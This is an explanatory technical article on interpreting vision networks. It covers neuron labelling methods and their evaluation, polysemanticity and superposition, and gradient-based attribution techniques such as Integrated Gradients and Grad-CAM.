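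Mu and Andreas also found that only 42% of the single-concept labels were unique to one unit, compared with 97% of the three-concept formulas, and took this as a sign that units are specialised. But with billions of possible formulas, even two very similar units would rarely get the same one.

A high IoU doesn't show that a unit is useful either. In the scene network, predictions were somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated high-IoU units (a correlation of 0.31). In a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the high-IoU units responded to crude cues such as the word "nobody".

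### Below the strongest responses

All these labels describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. A faster search made this practical by using the sizes and positions of the annotated regions to estimate which formulas could score well. It therefore computes the exact IoU of about 129 formulas per unit instead of roughly 40,000.

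| Activation range | Mean IoU | Ranges with an uninformative label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative labels score highest. Formulas for the weakest range are typically unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues found labels of this kind for every range in untrained networks, so the search evidently defaults to them when activations are random. Large areas overlap by chance, so if a range covers a third of all pixels and an unrelated union of colours covers half, their IoU will still be 0.25.

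Many units respond weakly to general things such as buildings or sky and strongly to something more specific, and the weak activations often surround the object that causes the strong ones. Other units have unrelated labels in different activation ranges. The labels of unit 368, for example, include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all five ranges were related. By this criterion, about 85% were polysemantic. They caution that this judgement is subjective, but a label for the top range alone leaves out much of what a typical unit does.

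### Finding the best formula

A beam search can miss the best formula because it discards combinations that look poor early on. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. For each unfinished formula, the search calculates limits on the IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the formula only if its upper limit is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve. The guarantee holds for formulas of a fixed maximum length, here three, built by adding one new concept at a time.

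With Broden, whose concepts often overlap, the beam search's formula differed from the optimal one for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Where they differed, the optimal search raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. These differences include ties, in which both formulas scored the same. Ties made up 27% of the differences in DenseNet-161.

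The wording of a formula matters even when two formulas have the same score. In one such tie, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Only the first formula implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the formulas score the same and the data don't support that implication.

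### Descriptions in free text

Formulas still depend on a list of concepts and on images in which people or a program have outlined those concepts. Free-text methods replace the outlines with models trained on images and language.

MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, labels a unit with a short free-form description. It starts from the images that activate the unit most strongly, and a captioning network trained on human-written descriptions of units generates candidate phrases. MILAN scores a phrase higher if it is likely given the active image regions but unlikely in general, which penalizes captions that would fit almost anything. Hernandez and colleagues reported high agreement with human descriptions, but Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) object in *LINE* that such captions are often too specific to capture a broad concept.

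CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, labels units using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar vectors. It takes unlabelled images and a long list of candidate words. It scores each word by how well the word's similarity to the images matches the unit's activations on them, and returns the word with the best score. The list is still fixed, but extending it requires no new annotation.

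SemanticLens, a 2025 framework for analysing large models, can also label units with CLIP. It averages the CLIP vectors of a unit's most activating images and chooses the candidate text whose vector is closest to the average. The label may be wrong if those images share something irrelevant to the unit. For example, if cats often sit in cartons, a carton unit may get the label "cat".

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by pairing each strongly activating image with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. If p and n are the CLIP vectors of the two images, each of length 1, the method replaces p with

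v = p − γ (p · n) n

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. It adds up these vectors, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and picks the text that matches the sum best.

In a space with one axis for "carton" and one for "cat", a photograph of a cat in a carton has the vector p = (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" has the larger value. A similar photograph without the carton has n = (0, 1). The product p · n is 0.8, and with γ = 1 the new vector is (0.6, 0), so "carton" now has the larger value.

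To measure the gain, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and divided the unit's mean activation on them by its maximum on real images. With a fixed list of labels on a ResNet-50, this ratio was 34.4% for the contrastive method, 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens. On a ResNet-101, the three methods were within two points of each other, about one standard error. Adding candidate labels from a vision-language model that had been given both sets of images helped more, raising CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50 to 38.9% and the contrastive method to 41.2%. Having good candidates thus seems to matter at least as much as the rule for choosing among them.

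LINE generates candidate labels in a loop. It starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. The output also includes the scores and pictures of every rejected concept. For one unit, the loop moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the final label for a quarter of units.

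Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels with the benchmark from *CoSy* (2024), which measures how well a unit's activation separates generated pictures of its label from other images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the four convolutional networks, LINE scored between 0.93 and 0.97, which is 0.04 to 0.09 above the best older method for each network. The largest gains, 0.15 and 0.18, were on two vision transformers.

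LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator, which could favour LINE. Switching LINE to another generator lowered its scores, but they remained higher than those of the other methods. A separate test used real photographs instead of generated images. It measured the correlation between each unit's activations and how well a model similar to CLIP judged the unit's label to fit each photograph. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. Its labels name things that strongly activate a unit, but they are of very little use for predicting how the unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

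### Errors from the second model

A wrong label may now come from the network that supplied the concept. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's blind spots, and it can also add its own errors. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar landscapes. Subtracting them removed most of CLIP's representation of "elephant", and the method labeled the unit "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

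Specialised images make this worse. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the two sets of images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as long as the original. With the basic list of diagnoses, the contrastive method did worse than both CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens. LINE similarly depends on its image generator, since a concept the generator can't draw will get a low score even if it is the right one.

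The location of the activity is often lost as well, because both 2026 methods reduce a convolutional unit's activation map to one number per image, usually the average. On a 7 × 7 map, an activation of 49 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as an activation of 1 everywhere. A unit that responds to the road beneath cars could get the label "car", because photographs of cars activate it. Network dissection would compare the unit's mask with the outline of the car and find little overlap. Its 2020 version also relied on a second model, but that model marked where each concept was.

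Some free-text methods try to preserve information about where a unit responds by cropping images around the active region before describing them. Describe-and-Dissect, one such method, did poorly on most networks in the LINE comparison. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to the crops, which can be so hard to recognise that the describing model produces vague phrases like "various perched creatures".

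## When a unit's label misleads

A unit's label can be too general or too specific. "Animal" is too general for a unit that responds only to dogs. It is true of every image that activates the unit, but anyone relying on it would expect the unit to respond to birds too. "Black cat" is too specific for a unit that responds to all cats. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most real mistakes are of one kind or the other. For example, "bird" is too general for a unit that responds only to birds in flight, and a label that names just one of a polysemantic unit's concepts is too specific. Many of the usual ways of checking labels detect only one of these errors.

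### A unit for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". The table scores four possible labels on three measures. Recall is the share of the active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit. (Some papers swap these two names, because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the concept as a predictor of the unit.)

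| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" have the same precision. Only IoU singles out "pet".

In the most common human check, people see the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, because nobody looks at the images on which the unit is inactive. The crowd workers who judged Network Dissection's labels did roughly this, so their answers can't rule out that many labels are too general. A worker who sees fifteen pictures of dogs might reject "animal" as too vague, but the question doesn't require them to.

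### Two tests for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. They took units whose correct concept they knew or could estimate well, then corrupted the record of which inputs show it. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's positive labels, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test marks random inputs as showing the concept until it has twice as many positive labels, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

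Five of the 18 measures passed, two were borderline and 11 failed. The table gives the share of real units whose score dropped, for the five measures that passed and four of those that failed.

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
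| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

The F1-score equals 2 · IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose their labels with one of the borderline measures, which passes with some settings and fails with others.

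Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 images, exactly the 10 that show its concept. Doubling the labels adds 10 wrong ones, but accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.9999, too little to notice. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because it ignores the images on which the unit is inactive and the concept absent. In the simulations, every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. Real units are often active on far fewer. To save effort, researchers sometimes draw half of their sample from the strongest activations, as is common for language models. The sample then resembles the human check, and correlation starts to miss labels that are too general, as the last row of the table shows.

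These results favour the measure behind Network Dissection over the human check used to validate it. However, the tests only show whether a worse label scores lower, and Network Dissection also needs a threshold. The wheel unit described earlier had an IoU of 100/1,200 = 0.083. If the concept grew by 800 irrelevant pixels outside the unit's active area, the IoU would fall to 100/2,000 = 0.05, as it should, but the bad label would still be above the threshold of 0.04.

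In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested several metrics on units with known functions, such as those in the output layer. They used each metric to score every pairing of a unit and a candidate concept, then checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Recall scored 0.67. IoU probably scores lower partly because it reduces each activation to active or inactive, and no single threshold suits every unit. The weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes a lot if a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

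### Testing labels with generated pictures

Precision is hard to measure for free-text labels because no dataset has every possible phrase marked in it. *CoSy*, the benchmark used to compare LINE with older methods, instead generates pictures of the label. It averages the unit's activation map for each of these pictures and for each photograph in a control set. The main score is the share of all pairs of a generated picture and a control photograph in which the generated picture activates the unit more.

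The method works well on units whose correct label is known. For 50 output units in each of four networks, the true class name scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. For 50 units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.95 and MILAN's 0.44, which is no better than chance. A third method, INVERT, scored 0.96, but it chooses its labels by maximising the same kind of score. Labels for units in earlier layers generally scored lower.

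MILAN's low score is difficult to interpret because MILAN produces labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. Such a label might be vague but true, and it would still score low on the benchmark.

The benchmark is also biased towards labels that are too specific. Suppose that a unit responds to all pets and that 1% of the control photographs show one. A generated cat then activates the unit more than at least 99% of the controls do, so "cat" scores at least 0.99, and "pet" can hardly do better. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of the correct labels, this score dropped for only 53% of units. They point out that the tolerance is in a sense deliberate, because some control photographs will contain the concept unlabelled, and a stricter measure would lower the scores of good labels. They suggest measuring precision on generated pictures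 and recall on real images, then combining the two into an F1-score.

This bias may help explain why LINE's labels scored well on the benchmark but correlated weakly with activations on real photographs. This pattern would arise if many labels described only a small part of what activates a unit, although mistakes by the model that judged the photographs could also lower the correlation.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

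If a unit responds to several unrelated things, a label that names only one of them is too specific. A popular explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022.

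A layer with four units can store six features if each feature activates a different pair of units:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| window | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit is polysemantic, since each responds to three features. But the next layer can detect a wheel by computing ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the first two units. The result is 1 for a wheel and 0 for any other single feature, and the same formula works for the other pairs. It fails when features appear together. A wheel next to water activates all four units, so all six detectors give 1, including the one for dogs. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely occur together.

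Superposition makes units polysemantic, but units can be polysemantic without it. Earlier, we rotated the axes of the wheel unit and the grass unit by 45 degrees. If a network had learned the rotated coordinates as its units, one of them would respond to both wheels and grass. But the network would have only two features in two units, so rotating the axes back would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this in the six-feature example, because there are more features than axes. A researcher who confuses the two cases may look for axes that separate all the features when none exist.

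A unit can also look polysemantic because people don't recognise what its images share. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 unit for which the images that activate it most strongly include toy windmills and dogs. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. CLIP sorts the images into dogs and windmills, so a method that relies on CLIP to judge similarity would count one feature as two.

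### How many units are polysemantic

Estimates of how many units are polysemantic vary widely. Dreyer and colleagues studied the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. For each unit, they cropped the 100 most activating images to the relevant region, divided the crops into two groups by their CLIP vectors, and compared the distances between the groups with the distances within them. The groups were clearly distinct for a few hundred units, and most units looked fairly monosemantic. Mu and Andreas classed 31% of units as polysemantic, and La Rosa and colleagues about 85%. These teams studied different networks, but the difference in criteria probably matters more, since Dreyer and colleagues looked only at each unit's strongest responses and La Rosa and colleagues looked at the whole range.

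*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a score for comparing units. They cluster the 50 image patches that activate a unit most, then multiply three quantities: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the dataset's classes, and how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. Units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 scored higher than units in the previous stage.

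This doesn't establish that deeper units are more polysemantic. Two of the three quantities are higher when clusters match classes or have clear names, and deeper layers tend to represent more nameable things anyway. The ranking of units is unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and the naming component correlated at 0.21 between two text encoders. Gupta and Kumar measure chance separation by rotating all the patch vectors together, which preserves the distances between them and so leaves any clusters intact.

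For ten high-scoring units, they also pasted new patches over the region of an image that most activated the unit. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this as causal support for the clusters. But both clusters come from the unit's 50 strongest patches, so a unit that responds to two things should respond to either patch.

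### Splitting a unit

If a unit responds to both dogs and mazes, different units in the layer below probably activate it in each case. Dreyer and colleagues use this to separate the two responses. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, they estimate each lower unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the upper unit's activation with respect to it. They then group images with similar contributions and treat each group as a "virtual" unit. A new image is assigned to the group whose contributions are most like its own. This method split one unit into "hairy dog" and "maze" units. Measured with CLIP, the groups were more distinct than those from an older method that compares activations in the unit's own layer.

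Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rebuild the network so that the split units actually exist. Their main example is unit 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They divide its incoming weights into those from lower units that matter mainly for clocks (W₁), those from lower units that matter mainly for cauliflowers (W₂), and the rest (W₀). Three new units use the weights W₁ + W₀, W₂ + W₀ and W₀. Since

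(W₁ + W₀) + (W₂ + W₀) − W₀ = W₁ + W₂ + W₀

adding the first two and subtracting the third restores the original activation, and the network's output doesn't change.

Across all the units they split, the new units' activation averaged 114% and 125% of the original for images of their own class, and −9% and −21% for images of the other class. The split works well for units of this kind, but it applies only to units that matter to two classes. Hesse and colleagues also chose the thresholds for finding those units by hand and tested only one layer. Later layers still receive only the sum of the new units. The value of unit 1660 alone isn't enough to tell a clock from a cauliflower, so the network must use other units to do so.

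### Combinations of units

Another response to polysemantic units is to study combinations of units, as Fong and Vedaldi did in Net2Vec. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes Net2Vec as a direct successor of Network Dissection that reverses the search, starting with a concept and looking for the units that represent it together. Such combinations usually represent a concept better than the best single unit does, so a layer can represent "dog" quite well even if none of its units should be labeled "dog". *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses a 16-unit version of Net2Vec as a baseline.

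A trained combination of units has an advantage over a single unit because its weights can adapt to the human annotations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues avoid giving combinations this advantage in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised and retitled 2026) by learning directions without concept labels. For each of 80 units in a ResNet-50 and 80 in a VGG-16, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most and approximated the whole layer's activations on those images as sums of ten non-negative patterns. They then compared the unit with the pattern that was most often the strongest.

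Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or the pattern and nine contrasting images, then had to choose which of two further images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In an initial experiment, people could sometimes succeed just by noticing the type of object, so the team chose contrasting images from similar categories.

| Network | Single units | Learned patterns |
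|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The gain is moderate but consistent, and larger in deeper layers. The task measures only whether the most strongly activating images have something recognisable in common, and Colin and colleagues admit that their control for object type only partly worked. The patterns mattered to the class scores at least as much as the units did, according to a gradient-based estimate, so the easier images don't seem to come from directions irrelevant to the output.

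Colin and colleagues also found that the ResNet-50 patterns were spread over more units than the VGG-16 patterns, and took this as a sign of greater superposition. But a rotation would also spread features over many units. And ten patterns are far fewer than the units in a typical layer, so the result shows that features don't line up with units, but not that features outnumber units.

None of this contradicts the rotation experiment, which compared units only with random directions.

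### The label depends on the probing images

Whatever the measure, a unit can only get a label that is on the list. If "pet" were missing from the six-image example, "dog" would rank first by IoU, with a high score of 0.67. The images matter as much as the list. Without the two dogs, the same unit would be active only on the cat, and "cat" would get a perfect IoU of 1.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that probing with different real datasets led to very different explanations, which suggests that an explanation may not hold outside the images used to produce it. They also found that the concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. This makes the explanations suspect, since a network is unlikely to recognise an easy class by way of a harder concept. In their studies with people,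 explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and Broden's vocabulary has 1,197.

Someone with access to the probing images can even change a label on purpose, without touching the network. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), Network Dissection labeled unit 191 in the conv5_3 layer "bus", but the label became "bed" after 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images were altered. The paper reports a similar result for MILAN, whose description changed from "buses" to "beds" after 800 of 36,500 images were altered. The perturbation had a strength of 3/255, or about 1% of the range of pixel values.

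Network Dissection is vulnerable to altered images because it labels a unit using only the top 0.5% of its activations. The altered images make up 4% of Broden, so they contain eight times as many positions as the unit's active area. If the unit responds strongly enough to them, they alone can determine the label. The alterations were carefully designed, and ordinary image noise may not have the same effect. The risk is greatest for an auditor who labels units using images supplied by someone with an interest in the result.

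Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different images from those used to choose it. This guards against labels that fit one set of images by chance, but two sets from the same collection will usually lack the same concepts.

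## How gradient-based attribution works

Gradient-based attribution works on one image at a time, whereas a unit's label describes what it responds to over a whole dataset. It takes one output, usually a class score, and gives every pixel or unit a number for how much it mattered to that output. Wang and colleagues point out that this problem has no unique solution, because one output must be divided among thousands of pixels and no rigorous definition of importance determines how. Each method therefore uses its own notion of importance, and two correctly computed maps of the same image can look quite different.

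### The plain gradient

If a class score S were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how strongly S depends on each pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image x₀ it behaves almost like one:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ gᵢ · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues shows the size of gᵢ, the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i. They interpret the brightest pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, which follows from the formula. They also expect these pixels to lie on the object, but the formula does not guarantee this.

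A pixel can have a large gradient without contributing to the score. Suppose the score is S = 5x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, and the image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3. The first pixel has five times the gradient of the second, but the whole score of 3 comes from the second.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ · gᵢ, fixes the problem in this example, since the pixels now get attributions of 0 and 3. For a weighted sum, the products add up to the score minus the bias. They also keep their sign, so the map can show evidence against a class.

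The product of the gradient and the input implicitly compares each pixel with zero, and what zero represents depends on the preprocessing. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image before training their network, so an input of zero represents the average image rather than a black one.

Attributions computed as gradient times input can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is ReLU(x − 10). The input's attribution is 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output has only risen to 0.01.

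### Saturation

Both methods fail on the toy network introduced at the beginning, in which two wheel units a and b feed a score y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a = b = 1, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. A tiny change in a or b leaves the ReLU's input negative, so both gradients are 0, as are both products of gradient and input. Both methods therefore assign no credit to a or b, even though these two units brought the score to its maximum of 1.

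This is called *saturation*. The zero gradients correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, but they don't show where the score came from.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at more than one point. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies this average by the total change in the pixel:

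IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy network with a baseline of a = b = 0, the path passes through the points a = b = α. While α is below 0.5, the ReLU is active and both gradients are 1. Above 0.5, both are 0. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each unit's attribution is (1 − 0) · 0.5 = 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property, *completeness*, always holds:

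Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

In integrated gradients, the pixel attributions sum to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the method adds up the small changes in the score along the path from the baseline to the image and assigns each change to the pixels that caused it.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time. The check matters because 20 points can be too few. In the toy network, they give each unit 0.45, so a tenth of the score is missing, while 300 points give each unit 0.497.

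Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any attribution should have. If the input and baseline differ in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel must get some credit. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. A straight path also treats interchangeable pixels equally, and they prove that no other single path always does so.

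These axioms don't settle every case. For the output min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the path. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders, which gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claim that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients. It supplies four other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

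### The baseline changes the answer

A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however steep the gradient, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. With a black baseline, for example, a cat's black fur gets zero attribution for the "cat" score.

A network with two input pixels shows how much depends on this choice. Let p be the brightness of a pixel of white paper and q the brightness of a pixel of black ink, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let the network's score be p − q. The image has p = 1 and q = 0, so the score is 1.

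| Baseline | Credit to the ink | Credit to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| black (p = q = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| mid-grey (p = q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| white (p = q = 1) | 1 | 0 |

All three attributions are complete. All three baselines score zero, which is the main check Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They also want a baseline to contain no signal. They prefer a black image partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges, but they acknowledge that an image of random noise would also contain no objects.

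In the toy network, the baseline a = 1, b = 0 already has the full score of 1. The input's score therefore does not differ from the baseline's, and both units receive zero attribution.

The choice of baseline affects what an attribution map measures, so Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use black, the actual background of the images. For DNA sequences they sometimes average over many shuffled versions of the original sequence. Ordinary photographs have no natural background, so it makes sense to compute the map with several baselines and distrust any feature that appears with only one.

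### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also uses a baseline but avoids the integral. It runs the network on the baseline and on the image, and records how much the input and output of every ReLU change. On the way back, it replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the ratio of these changes:

multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

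In the toy network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. Each unit again gets 0.5, this time from a single backward pass.

The ratios depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that always give the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, f and g both output 1. DeepLIFT's multipliers give attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂ in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT's difference between f and g is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels, but someone studying the internal computation may want attributions that differ when the computation does.

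The multiplier method, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, also gives all the credit for min(x₁, x₂) to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately so that both inputs can get credit.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each lower unit gets a share in proportion to its activation times the connecting weight. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit above them, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. In ReLU networks, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor and apart from adjustments for numerical stability. Later versions use other rules, such as ones that favour positive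 contributions, so "LRP" can refer to several quite different maps.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, because the gradient can change sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh set of random numbers with standard deviation σ. The map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to across images close to the original, and σ sets how far those images vary from it.

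Averaging gradients over noise doesn't solve saturation unless the noise is large. In the toy network at a = b = 1, the gradient is 1 when the noise pushes a + b below 1 and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is therefore the probability that this happens, about 0.0002 for σ = 0.2 and 0.08 for σ = 0.5.

### Changing the backward pass

The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus differs from the plain gradient only at the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed a variant called *guided backpropagation*, partly because deconvolution works poorly without recorded pooling positions, and their network had no max pooling, so it had none to record.

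The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all send a signal backwards from the output, but they treat ReLUs differently. The plain gradient lets the signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution lets it through only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the ReLU's input. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if both are positive.

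| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out in guided backpropagation only if a path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output. The map is meant to show evidence that features supporting the output are present. It has many more zero pixels than the plain gradient, so it looks much cleaner.

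But the discarded signals can be important. If a = b = 0.4 in the toy network, then y = 0.8, nothing is saturated, and the gradient is 1 for both units. Each unit raises the score by reducing the ReLU's output, which the formula for y subtracts. The backward signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation drop it and give both units zero. Neither method can show how a unit helps a class by suppressing evidence against it. Tests on networks with randomised weights exposed a more serious problem with guided backpropagation.

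### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to meaningful things such as object parts and its activation maps still show where those things are. For each unit k, the method averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions of the activation map Aₖ, which gives the unit a single weight:

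αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and removes negative values:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

A high value means units whose activity tends to raise the class score are active in that region. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without this step, the map sometimes also highlighted other objects.

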